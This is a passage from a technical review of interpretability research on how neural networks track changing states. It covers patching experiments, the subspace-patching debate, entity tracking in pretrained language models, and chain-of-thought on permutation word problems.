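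On S3, a wrong theory would still predict the right answer about one time in six, so the test needs many pairs. On S5, the chance is one in 120. No published study appears to have swapped segment products in a transformer trained on the word problem, but several have swapped states.

### Swapping cosets in recurrent networks

Zhang and Li swapped partial states in LSTMs and GRUs trained on A5, at the stage where the networks tracked only the places of two objects. There are 20 possible pairs of places.

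To find where a network stored the pair, they averaged its internal state separately for each of the 20 pairs. They then found the directions in which these averages differed most. Three directions were enough in four of the six networks, and the other two needed seven. If P is the projection onto these directions, the swap is

r′ = r + (d − r) P,

where r is the recipient's internal state and d is the donor's. Everything outside the chosen directions stays as it was in the recipient.

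After swapping at position 50, they fed the network the recipient's remaining 50 updates. Suppose the donor had the two objects in places 4 and 2, and the recipient's next update moves whatever is in place 4 to place 1 and whatever is in place 2 to place 5. The network should then put the objects in places 1 and 5. In general, if the donor's coset is Hq and the recipient's later updates multiply to w, the predicted coset is Hqw, regardless of the donor's own later updates.

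Over the next 50 positions, 90.0% to 99.9% of the answers were in the predicted coset, where chance is 5%. Copying the network's whole state at that layer gave results within 2.5 percentage points of these. When Zhang and Li swapped everything except the chosen directions, 89.1% to 99.9% of the answers stayed in the recipient's coset. In two of the networks, they also replaced the layer's state with random noise of the same size or with shuffled values, and agreement with the donor was then 4% to 6.5%.

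In the networks that needed seven directions, the seven split into a group of three and a group of four. Swapping either group alone gave 16% to 21% agreement with the donor, while swapping both gave more than 99%. A researcher who tested only one group might have concluded that the network didn't use the information.

The experiment shows what information the directions contain and that the networks use it step by step. These cosets come from a subgroup that isn't normal, so the networks couldn't have made the later predictions by merging coset summaries.

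### State swaps in transformers

The closest transformer experiments use looped models. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) describes ten looped transformers that process 32 actions. In all ten, the answer at position 8 first became correct in loop 8. The researchers replaced the vector at that position and loop with one from a donor run, which had a different state at position 8 but the same later actions. They counted only pairs of runs for which the swap should change the later states. In every model, for all 237 such pairs, the answers at positions 9 to 32 all matched the donor run's.

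This is very clean evidence that the state at position 8 drives everything after it, as a sequential algorithm requires. The researchers add that the result doesn't show that the state is a unique symbolic code, because the vector may also contain other information.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) tested two kinds of looped transformer on a related task. The models start from one entity and follow a list of relations to others. Each relation is a permutation of the entities, so the task amounts to tracking a single object. One kind of model passes the current entity along the sequence. The swaps used 64 queries of 14 hops, longer than any in training, and a donor with a different starting entity but the same relations. Swapping at position 5 produced the predicted next entity in 90.6% of cases and the predicted final answer in 73.4%. Swapping at position 12, beyond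 the training range, produced the predicted next entity in 56% of cases.

The other kind keeps the current entity at one fixed position and reads a new relation in each loop. When Liang and colleagues replaced the vector at that position with the donor's, the model applied the recipient's next relation to the donor's entity. This is a stronger prediction, because copying the donor's next entity would usually give a different result.

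*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, shows why that difference matters. In one example, the recipient has an intermediate value of 2 and then adds 3, while the donor has an intermediate value of 12 and a final answer of 11. If the swap transfers the intermediate value, the recipient should answer 15. If it copies the donor's answer, the recipient should answer 11. None of 384 swaps produced the predicted answer, although 13 changed the answer to something else. Counting only changed answers would have given weak evidence of a transfer.

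Such a negative result applies only to the places tested. The model may spread the value over several tokens, much as the two recurrent networks needed both groups of directions. We also can't infer what an ordinary transformer holds at its patching frontier from the results on looped transformers, because those models advance along the sequence by design or by training.

### Backup pathways

Deleting a component can make it seem less important than it is if another component takes over. In the standard example, GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave something to" with "Mary". According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing the attention heads that normally supply the name reduces the model's margin for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29. Backup heads roughly triple their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68.

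*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some of this apparent repair is already present before anything is removed. Certain heads counteract the main ones in a normal run, so removing the main ones also removes one cause of that counteraction. Under either explanation, a small effect from removing a component doesn't show that it normally does little.

Single-position deletion is vulnerable to this problem. If positions 40 and 41 both hold a usable product, deleting either one may do no damage, and the important positions will look sparser than they are. Suffix deletion is safer because it removes all the copies in a long stretch at once. *Conditional Co-Ablation* similarly removes the main components and their backups together. Prefix patching is safer still. If the first update reaches the answer by two routes and the patch restores only one, the other still carries the corrupted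 version, and the NLD stays below 1.

### Activations the model never meets

Deleting a vector replaces it with zeros, which no position holds in a normal run. The deletion may therefore damage the output because later layers can't process the zeros, even if they didn't need the deleted information. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes another risk, *hidden pathways*, which are inactive on normal inputs but affect the output when an intervention produces an unusual vector.

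This weakens the evidence from deletion experiments that find damage. It matters less for the main suffix result, that deleting longer and longer stretches does no damage, because zeros that disrupted the later layers would make those stretches look more important than they are.

Prefix patching copies vectors from real runs, but combining two runs can still produce a layer that no single sequence would. If the model uses one of the candidate algorithms, the patch that locates the frontier avoids this problem. In a scan, every position beyond 2^l − 1 holds a product that doesn't include the first update, so it is the same in both runs. Restoring the positions up to 2^l − 1 therefore reproduces the clean run's entire layer. The same is true of a sequential algorithm at its own frontier.

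The results for the middle region of the parity-associative models are more doubtful, because there the prefix has one parity history and the last position has another, which can't happen in a normal run. The wrong parity of the answers is still informative, but the exact NLD may depend on how the model handles the contradiction.

### Dormant directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny network to show a further problem with patching only some directions of a vector. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. Only the third value carries information to the output, because the first is not connected to it and the second is connected but always 0.

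Suppose x is 1, and a researcher patches in the direction (1, 1, 0) from a run where x is 5. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if x were 5. But neither of the two values the patch changed carries the input to the output in a normal run. The patch activated the second value, which was dormant, because the first value differs between the two runs.

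They found something similar in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task. They trained a single direction in a feedforward layer that earlier work had found to contribute little. Patching only that direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, although patching the layer's entire hidden activation slightly increased it. When they kept only the part of the direction that can reach the output, the effect fell to 13.5%.

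Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They also point out that the trained direction changed the model's actual answer in at most 4.2% of cases, and they take this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that half of the preference is a lot for one component, since several usually contribute to the same signal.

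Wu and colleagues also argue that the test would reject even the third hidden value in the tiny network, because the part of that direction that can reach the output moves the answer only from 1 to 1.8. They get 1.8 because they leave that part at its shortened length. If it is rescaled to unit length, as in Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch, it moves the answer all the way to 5. But then the (1, 1, 0) direction passes too, so we can't use the tiny network to tell whether the test works.

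Later work strengthens the practical worry. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted hidden pathways in pretrained language models to be able to tell which interventions relied on them. On a task about gender, these pathways accounted for most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the successful patches along trained directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute much of the problem to the training objective, because rewarding ever larger effects favours directions whose effect the rest of the vector normally counteracts. In a film-review example, patching one trained direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole vector did. They recommend always comparing a partial patch with a patch of the whole vector.

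Li and colleagues' prefix patching copies whole vectors and trains no directions, so this objection doesn't apply to it in the same form. Zhang and Li did choose directions, but they computed them from averages of the internal states rather than training them to have a large effect. Swapping those directions did no better than swapping the layer's whole state in 17 of 18 tests, and in the other it did better by a tenth of a percentage point. An agreement rate close to 100% could hide some advantage for the directions, but there is no sign of the pattern Makelov and colleagues found, in which swapping part of the state works but swapping all of it doesn't.

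### Several algorithms, one pattern

The results of even a faultless patching experiment can fit more than one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds that several incompatible explanations of the same network often meet current standards in interpretability research, and that choosing the simplest doesn't reliably leave just one. For the word problem, alternatives to the scan include the network that collects lists of updates and the hybrid that merges for four layers and then advances in blocks of 16.

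The remaining candidates can be separated by measuring where their predictions differ. For an answer at position 99, the frontier of a scan with one merge per layer reaches the answer after layer 7. The hybrid's frontier is at position 3 after layer 4, then moves 16 positions per layer and reaches the answer only after layer 10. Li and colleagues published their frontiers as heat maps without fitting a growth rate, so excluding the hybrid would require measuring those layers separately.

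The researcher has to choose donors more carefully for the list-collecting network, because multiplying its lists gives the same answers as the scan's products. The researcher can pick two donors whose last four updates differ but have the same product. In a scan that keeps only the product, vectors from both donors should have the same effect on the answer, and so should their average. The average of two different lists generally matches neither list, so a network that still had to multiply the updates would probably get the answer wrong.

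## What the tests show in pretrained language models

The permutation results of Li and colleagues show which algorithms a language model can learn, but not which ones it uses to track events described in words. Other researchers have since probed and patched pretrained models without training them further. Most of these tests use small programs or short texts about objects in boxes.

### Objects in boxes

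*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, by Tang, Zhao and colleagues, uses a task that Kim and Schuster introduced in 2023. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, such as an apple in Box 0 and a peach in Box 1, and then describes up to 12 operations. *Put* adds a new object to a box, *remove* takes an object out, and *move* transfers one between boxes. The prompt ends with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as "Box 1 contains the". The researchers mainly studied CodeLlama-13B and repeated the probing on Llama-3.1-70B.

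A model could update a record of all seven boxes as it reads, or it could wait for the question and then collect information about only the queried box. To find out which, the researchers trained two sets of linear probes on the vector at the final "the". Each set had one probe for each of the 100 possible objects. The first set predicted which box an object was in, if any, and the second predicted only whether it was in the queried box.

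For objects mentioned in the prompt, the all-box probes in CodeLlama stayed below 0.3 accuracy, where chance is about 0.12, while the queried-box probes came close to 0.9. Llama showed the same pattern. Other probes could tell which objects the prompt had mentioned, so the vector contained the objects but did not group them by box.

The 0.9 is less impressive than it looks because only about one mentioned object in seven is in the queried box, so a probe that always answered "not there" would be right about 86% of the time. The probes did far better than guessing, but they found only 63% of the objects in the box, and only 57% of the objects they placed there were actually in it.

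The low all-box accuracy is also consistent with the model storing each box's contents where the text last mentions that box, instead of collecting everything at the end. To test this, the researchers probed the box number in each operation for the box's contents so far. CodeLlama's probes found only 29% of the objects present, and only 13% of their positive answers were correct. But the researchers probed only the last layer, which later positions can't read, so they could easily have missed a state stored for later use.

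### Earlier states at the last word

Tang and colleagues tested whether the model, once it reaches the question, still works through the operations on the queried box one at a time, from layer to layer. If it did, the box's original contents should become readable in the earliest layers, followed by each later state. In both models, however, the probes for earlier states peaked in about the same layers as the probe for the final state, with lower accuracy. The researchers concluded that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel at the last word.

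This test has little power, because consecutive states are almost identical. In the paper's main example, the prompt mentions nine objects, and the last operation adds the apple to Box 1, which already contains the peach and the watch. A probe that read only the final state would therefore be right about the earlier state for eight of the nine objects. Scoring only the apple, the object that changed, would separate the two states much better. The linear probes could also have missed a non-linear encoding.

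An associative scan would give the same result too, because its last position never holds an earlier state. The probes could therefore detect step-by-step updating at the last word, but they can't distinguish a scan from a single lookup that collects everything at once. Tang and colleagues contrast their finding with Li and colleagues' models, which combine permutations over successive layers, but neither group found any sign of step-by-step updating.

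Tang and colleagues suspect that the remaining difference comes mainly from the prompts, which name the objects that each operation affects. A model may therefore have little need to compute intermediate states. The task requires almost no composition, because an object's place depends only on the last valid operation that mentions it, or on the opening list if none does. After "move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", the apple is in Box 1 regardless of what happened before. A fixed number of layers is enough to find the last mention, however many operations there are. A permutation of places is different, because where it sends the apple depends on where the apple already was.

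*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* suggests that this difference matters in practice. Pretrained models, including two versions of Olmo 3 7B, did well on the easiest class of problems and clearly worse on *aperiodic* ones, in which repeating an update never makes the state cycle. The box operations are aperiodic, since moving the apple to Box 1 a second time changes nothing. The models failed completely on the general class, which includes permutations such as swaps, where repeating the same swap restores the original state.

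The models in the box study also often gave wrong answers. With the bare prompts used for the probes, CodeLlama listed the exact contents only 12.6% of the time after one operation on the queried box, with empty boxes excluded. Llama did so 28.8% of the time with empty boxes included. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised Llama's score to 91.3%, but the study didn't probe for the current contents in that setting. The earlier-state results, however, come only from prompts that the models answered correctly.

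### A removal that applies to every box

The same study produced stronger evidence about individual operations. The model handles *Put* much as it handles the opening list of contents. Attention heads find the phrase that mentions the queried box and copy the object from it. *Remove* is harder to explain, because the model has to leave out an object that the text names twice.

To see how it does this, Tang and colleagues compared prompts with and without a removal. Adding a removal raised the scores of most objects in the prompt, but the removed object's score rose least, so it fell in the ranking. The effect was similar but weaker when the removal was from a box other than the one in the question.

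Probes could read a "removed" tag at two places in the phrase, the object's name and the box number. When the researchers erased the tag only at the object's name in the early layers, the object came back into the answer, but erasing it only at the box number had no effect. As with the country names in Shalev Merin's experiments, the information was readable at a token where the model didn't use it. The tag the model did use marks an object as removed but doesn't record which box it was removed from.

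This shortcut works on the original task because each object is in only one box. It should fail in three situations absent from the original task. The researchers wrote 300 prompts for each situation, and the table shows how often the models wrongly left out an object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
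| Two boxes contain the same kind of object, and the text removes one of them | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object and then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag fixed 66% of CodeLlama's failures in the first situation and 73% in the second, but only 24% in the third, where the model also has to put the two operations in the right order.

Few studies of a network's internals predict errors that nobody had looked for, and these predictions fit CodeLlama well. They fit Llama less well, because it almost always handled the returning object correctly and so must use something besides a permanent tag. The first situation is also ambiguous, because an instruction to take the hat out of Box 0 implies that the hat is there. A model that leaves out the hat may be treating the box number as a mistake.

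Tang and colleagues also suggest that writing out the steps helps because it shortens the text over which the tag at the box number has to last. That tag weakens as the list of operations grows. But removal depends on the tag at the object's name, which stays fairly stable, and they didn't test this explanation on written reasoning.

### Swaps that don't name the objects

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) studied four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, using an operation that doesn't name the objects. Boxes R, S and T start with a rabbit, a sock and a toy, and the model must predict what R contains after the items in R and S are swapped.

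Patching showed that information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the final token, in late layers. If the model had rewritten the contents of the boxes after the swap, this information should have gone through Box R. Information about the boxes went through the swap sentence and the question. Oh and Demberg conclude that the model keeps the original pairs and applies the swap only when it retrieves the answer. For a question about R, it looks up S's original entry instead, which contains the sock.

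The researchers then identified the attention heads involved. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. One group of heads seems to determine which entry the model reads. When the researchers replaced these heads' attention pattern with the one from a prompt that required the first entry, the score of the rabbit, the first object in the original prompt, rose by 6.79.

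Copying the vector at the colon before the answer had a stronger effect for all three boxes than copying the one at the full stop after the swap. This comparison is biased toward the colon, because in late layers its vector may already contain the answer, so the sock's direct route is better evidence.

The result supports Tang and colleagues' view that models wait for the question. But it doesn't show how a model would combine several swaps, because a single swap requires only one redirection. In one test, Oh and Demberg added a second, distracting swap, and they left longer sequences to future work. Several swaps of the same boxes would require the model to compose redirections, and the difference between a scan and a sequential algorithm would then start to matter.

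### Following references through a program

Programs make it easier to write tests that require several dependent steps. In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026), a model reads lines such as K = apple, B = K and D = B, mixed with other chains of the same kind, and has to give the value of D. The researchers measured the longest chain each model followed with at least 80% accuracy. This length limit is similar to the tracked length measure used for permutations.

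Thirteen pretrained models followed only 1.4 to 3.6 lines (the fractions come from interpolation). More layers didn't help. Olmo 3 32B has 64 layers and Olmo 3 7B has 32, but both followed about 2.6 lines. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 292 billion parameters, followed only four. A sequential algorithm and a scan would both follow more lines with more layers if they used the whole network, so these models must be using only a small part of their depth for this task.

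When Jin and colleagues patched one reference at a time within that short range, the nearest reference affected the final position first. This order suggests that the pretrained model used dependent steps on a task that requires them, although the evidence covers only one or two steps.

Training a small addition to one layer of Qwen3-8B, with all the original weights frozen, raised accuracy on 24-line chains from 15.5% to 99%. A version trained on longer programs followed 50 lines. The addition had only 65,537 parameters and couldn't move information between tokens, so the frozen layers could evidently do much more than they did by default.

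In the modified model, probes could read 16-line chains up to line 5 after layer 16, and up to lines 6, 6, 8, 9, 13 and 16 after the next six layers. An advance of one line per layer would have reached only line 11 by layer 22, while doubling at each layer would have reached line 16 by layer 18. Attention reached two lines up the chain at first, and then three, four, six and seven. This pattern resembles the algorithm suggested earlier for growth between linear and exponential. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers blocked attention to the preceding line of the chain in layers 14 to 22, but barely changed when they blocked it in layers 23 to 29.

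The addition also worked better on models with more pretraining. The same procedure let an Olmo model follow 10.2 lines after 84 billion tokens of pretraining and 23.7 after 336 billion, while the unmodified model followed fewer than two. Pretraining had built up an ability that the unmodified model didn't use. The scans that Li and colleagues found in fine-tuned Pythia models may also rely on an ability that went unused before fine-tuning.

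Other work on code shows how hard it is to tell when a model has finished a computation. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests models that predict the single-digit result of a short Python program. At every layer, the researchers tried to read the answer with a linear probe. They also copied the vector at the end of the prompt into a second prompt that contained the question but no code, then ran the model's remaining layers.

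In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe found the answer an average of 10.7 layers before the copied vector produced it. Across 16 models, the gap was 24% to 42% of the network's depth. A probe has a one in ten chance of guessing a digit at any layer, so its first correct answer comes too early, but the main findings held when Chen and colleagues required two or three correct layers in a row. The copied vector may produce the answer too late, because the remaining layers normally also have access to the code. Even so, the layer where a probe can first read a state is a poor guide to when the model can use it.

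*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents permutations as program sessions that alternate variable changes with printed values. Transformers still failed to learn the task in this form, while suitable linear recurrent networks did well.

Chess is another useful test because a move can be written as two squares without naming the piece, so the model has to infer which piece is moving. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) provides 10 million games for such tests. It also cites evidence that a model can predict well even when the states recovered from it are incoherent, so good moves alone wouldn't show that a model tracks the board.

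### The A5 word problem in words

He and colleagues gave the A5 word problem to four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They labeled the 60 elements as orientations of an object, such as "Upright-North". Each prompt gave a starting orientation, a list of rotations, and a table showing where each rotation leads from every orientation. The model had to name the final orientation, so chance accuracy was 1/60, or 0.017.

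The models could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning (a chain of thought) before answering. In one comparison, the researchers replaced the finished chain with the same number of meaningless filler tokens and made the model answer immediately. In another, they allowed no chain.

| Qwen3-32B on A5 | 4 rotations | 6 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With its written chain | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
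| With filler instead | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 0.030 at any length. This held even with no filler to interfere, so the models' successes must have depended almost entirely on the text they wrote. Accuracy improved only when the models could write at least 512 tokens.

The controls contradict the conclusion that A5 is too hard for a single pass. He and colleagues repeated the test on two solvable groups with 60 elements, where constant-depth solutions exist. With four rotations, Qwen3-32B scored 0.60 and 0.65 with its chain. With filler, no model scored above 0.04 at any length, although the researchers had expected filler to do almost no harm on these groups. They conclude that the models step through all three problems in writing and don't use the constant-depth solutions.

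Qwen3-14B tracked a coin through four possible flips with 99% accuracy with a chain, but only 46% with filler. Too few layers can't explain this gap, because the task is parity, which a single layer can compute. Depth can't explain the failure on A5 at length 4 either. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and scored 0.01 with filler, while the eight-layer models that He and colleagues trained on the task tracked about 110 updates.

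The format of the problem is a more likely explanation. The small models had learned the multiplication table during training, whereas Qwen3 had to read it from the prompt, so four rotations required four lookups, each starting from the previous result. Jin and colleagues' pretrained models became unreliable after about four references, and Qwen3-8B fell from 83.5% accuracy at three lines to 54% at four. The two tasks aren't identical, but both suggest that models can chain only a few lookups in a single pass when they haven't been trained to do so, whatever the group.

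The experiment doesn't show what causes the decline with length, which occurs even with a written chain. Longer problems need more text, so the limit of 2,048 tokens may have cut some chains short. The models could also have made mistakes in individual lookups.

Erasing a finished chain also doesn't show how the model wrote it, because the erasure changes only what the final pass can read. The models that Liu and colleagues trained could ignore written states. Testing whether a model computes each written orientation from the previous one would require changing one orientation in the middle of the chain and checking whether the next ones follow from the changed value.

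Experiments by He and colleagues on small transformers show that training also limits how much work a model does between written steps. Four-layer models that wrote every prefix product solved A5 at all lengths up to 128, but fell to chance when filler replaced the products. Models that wrote only every second product, or fewer, stayed at chance. Yet four-layer models could track about 30 updates in one pass when they had a training target at every position. Four layers were therefore more than enough for two updates between written products, but the models didn't learn to do them.

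In experiments on mathematics problems, the final pass seems mostly to find a result that the model has already written in its chain. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 0.52 to 0.60 on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, while shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 0.045. With only the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the problems from the AIME 2024 competition, and that half already contained the answer to 38%.

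Written reasoning can work for much longer sequences, but not reliably. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* tested ten models on five documents, each describing 1,000 events in which people swap rooms. By reasoning alone, three models solved all five documents and five solved at most one.
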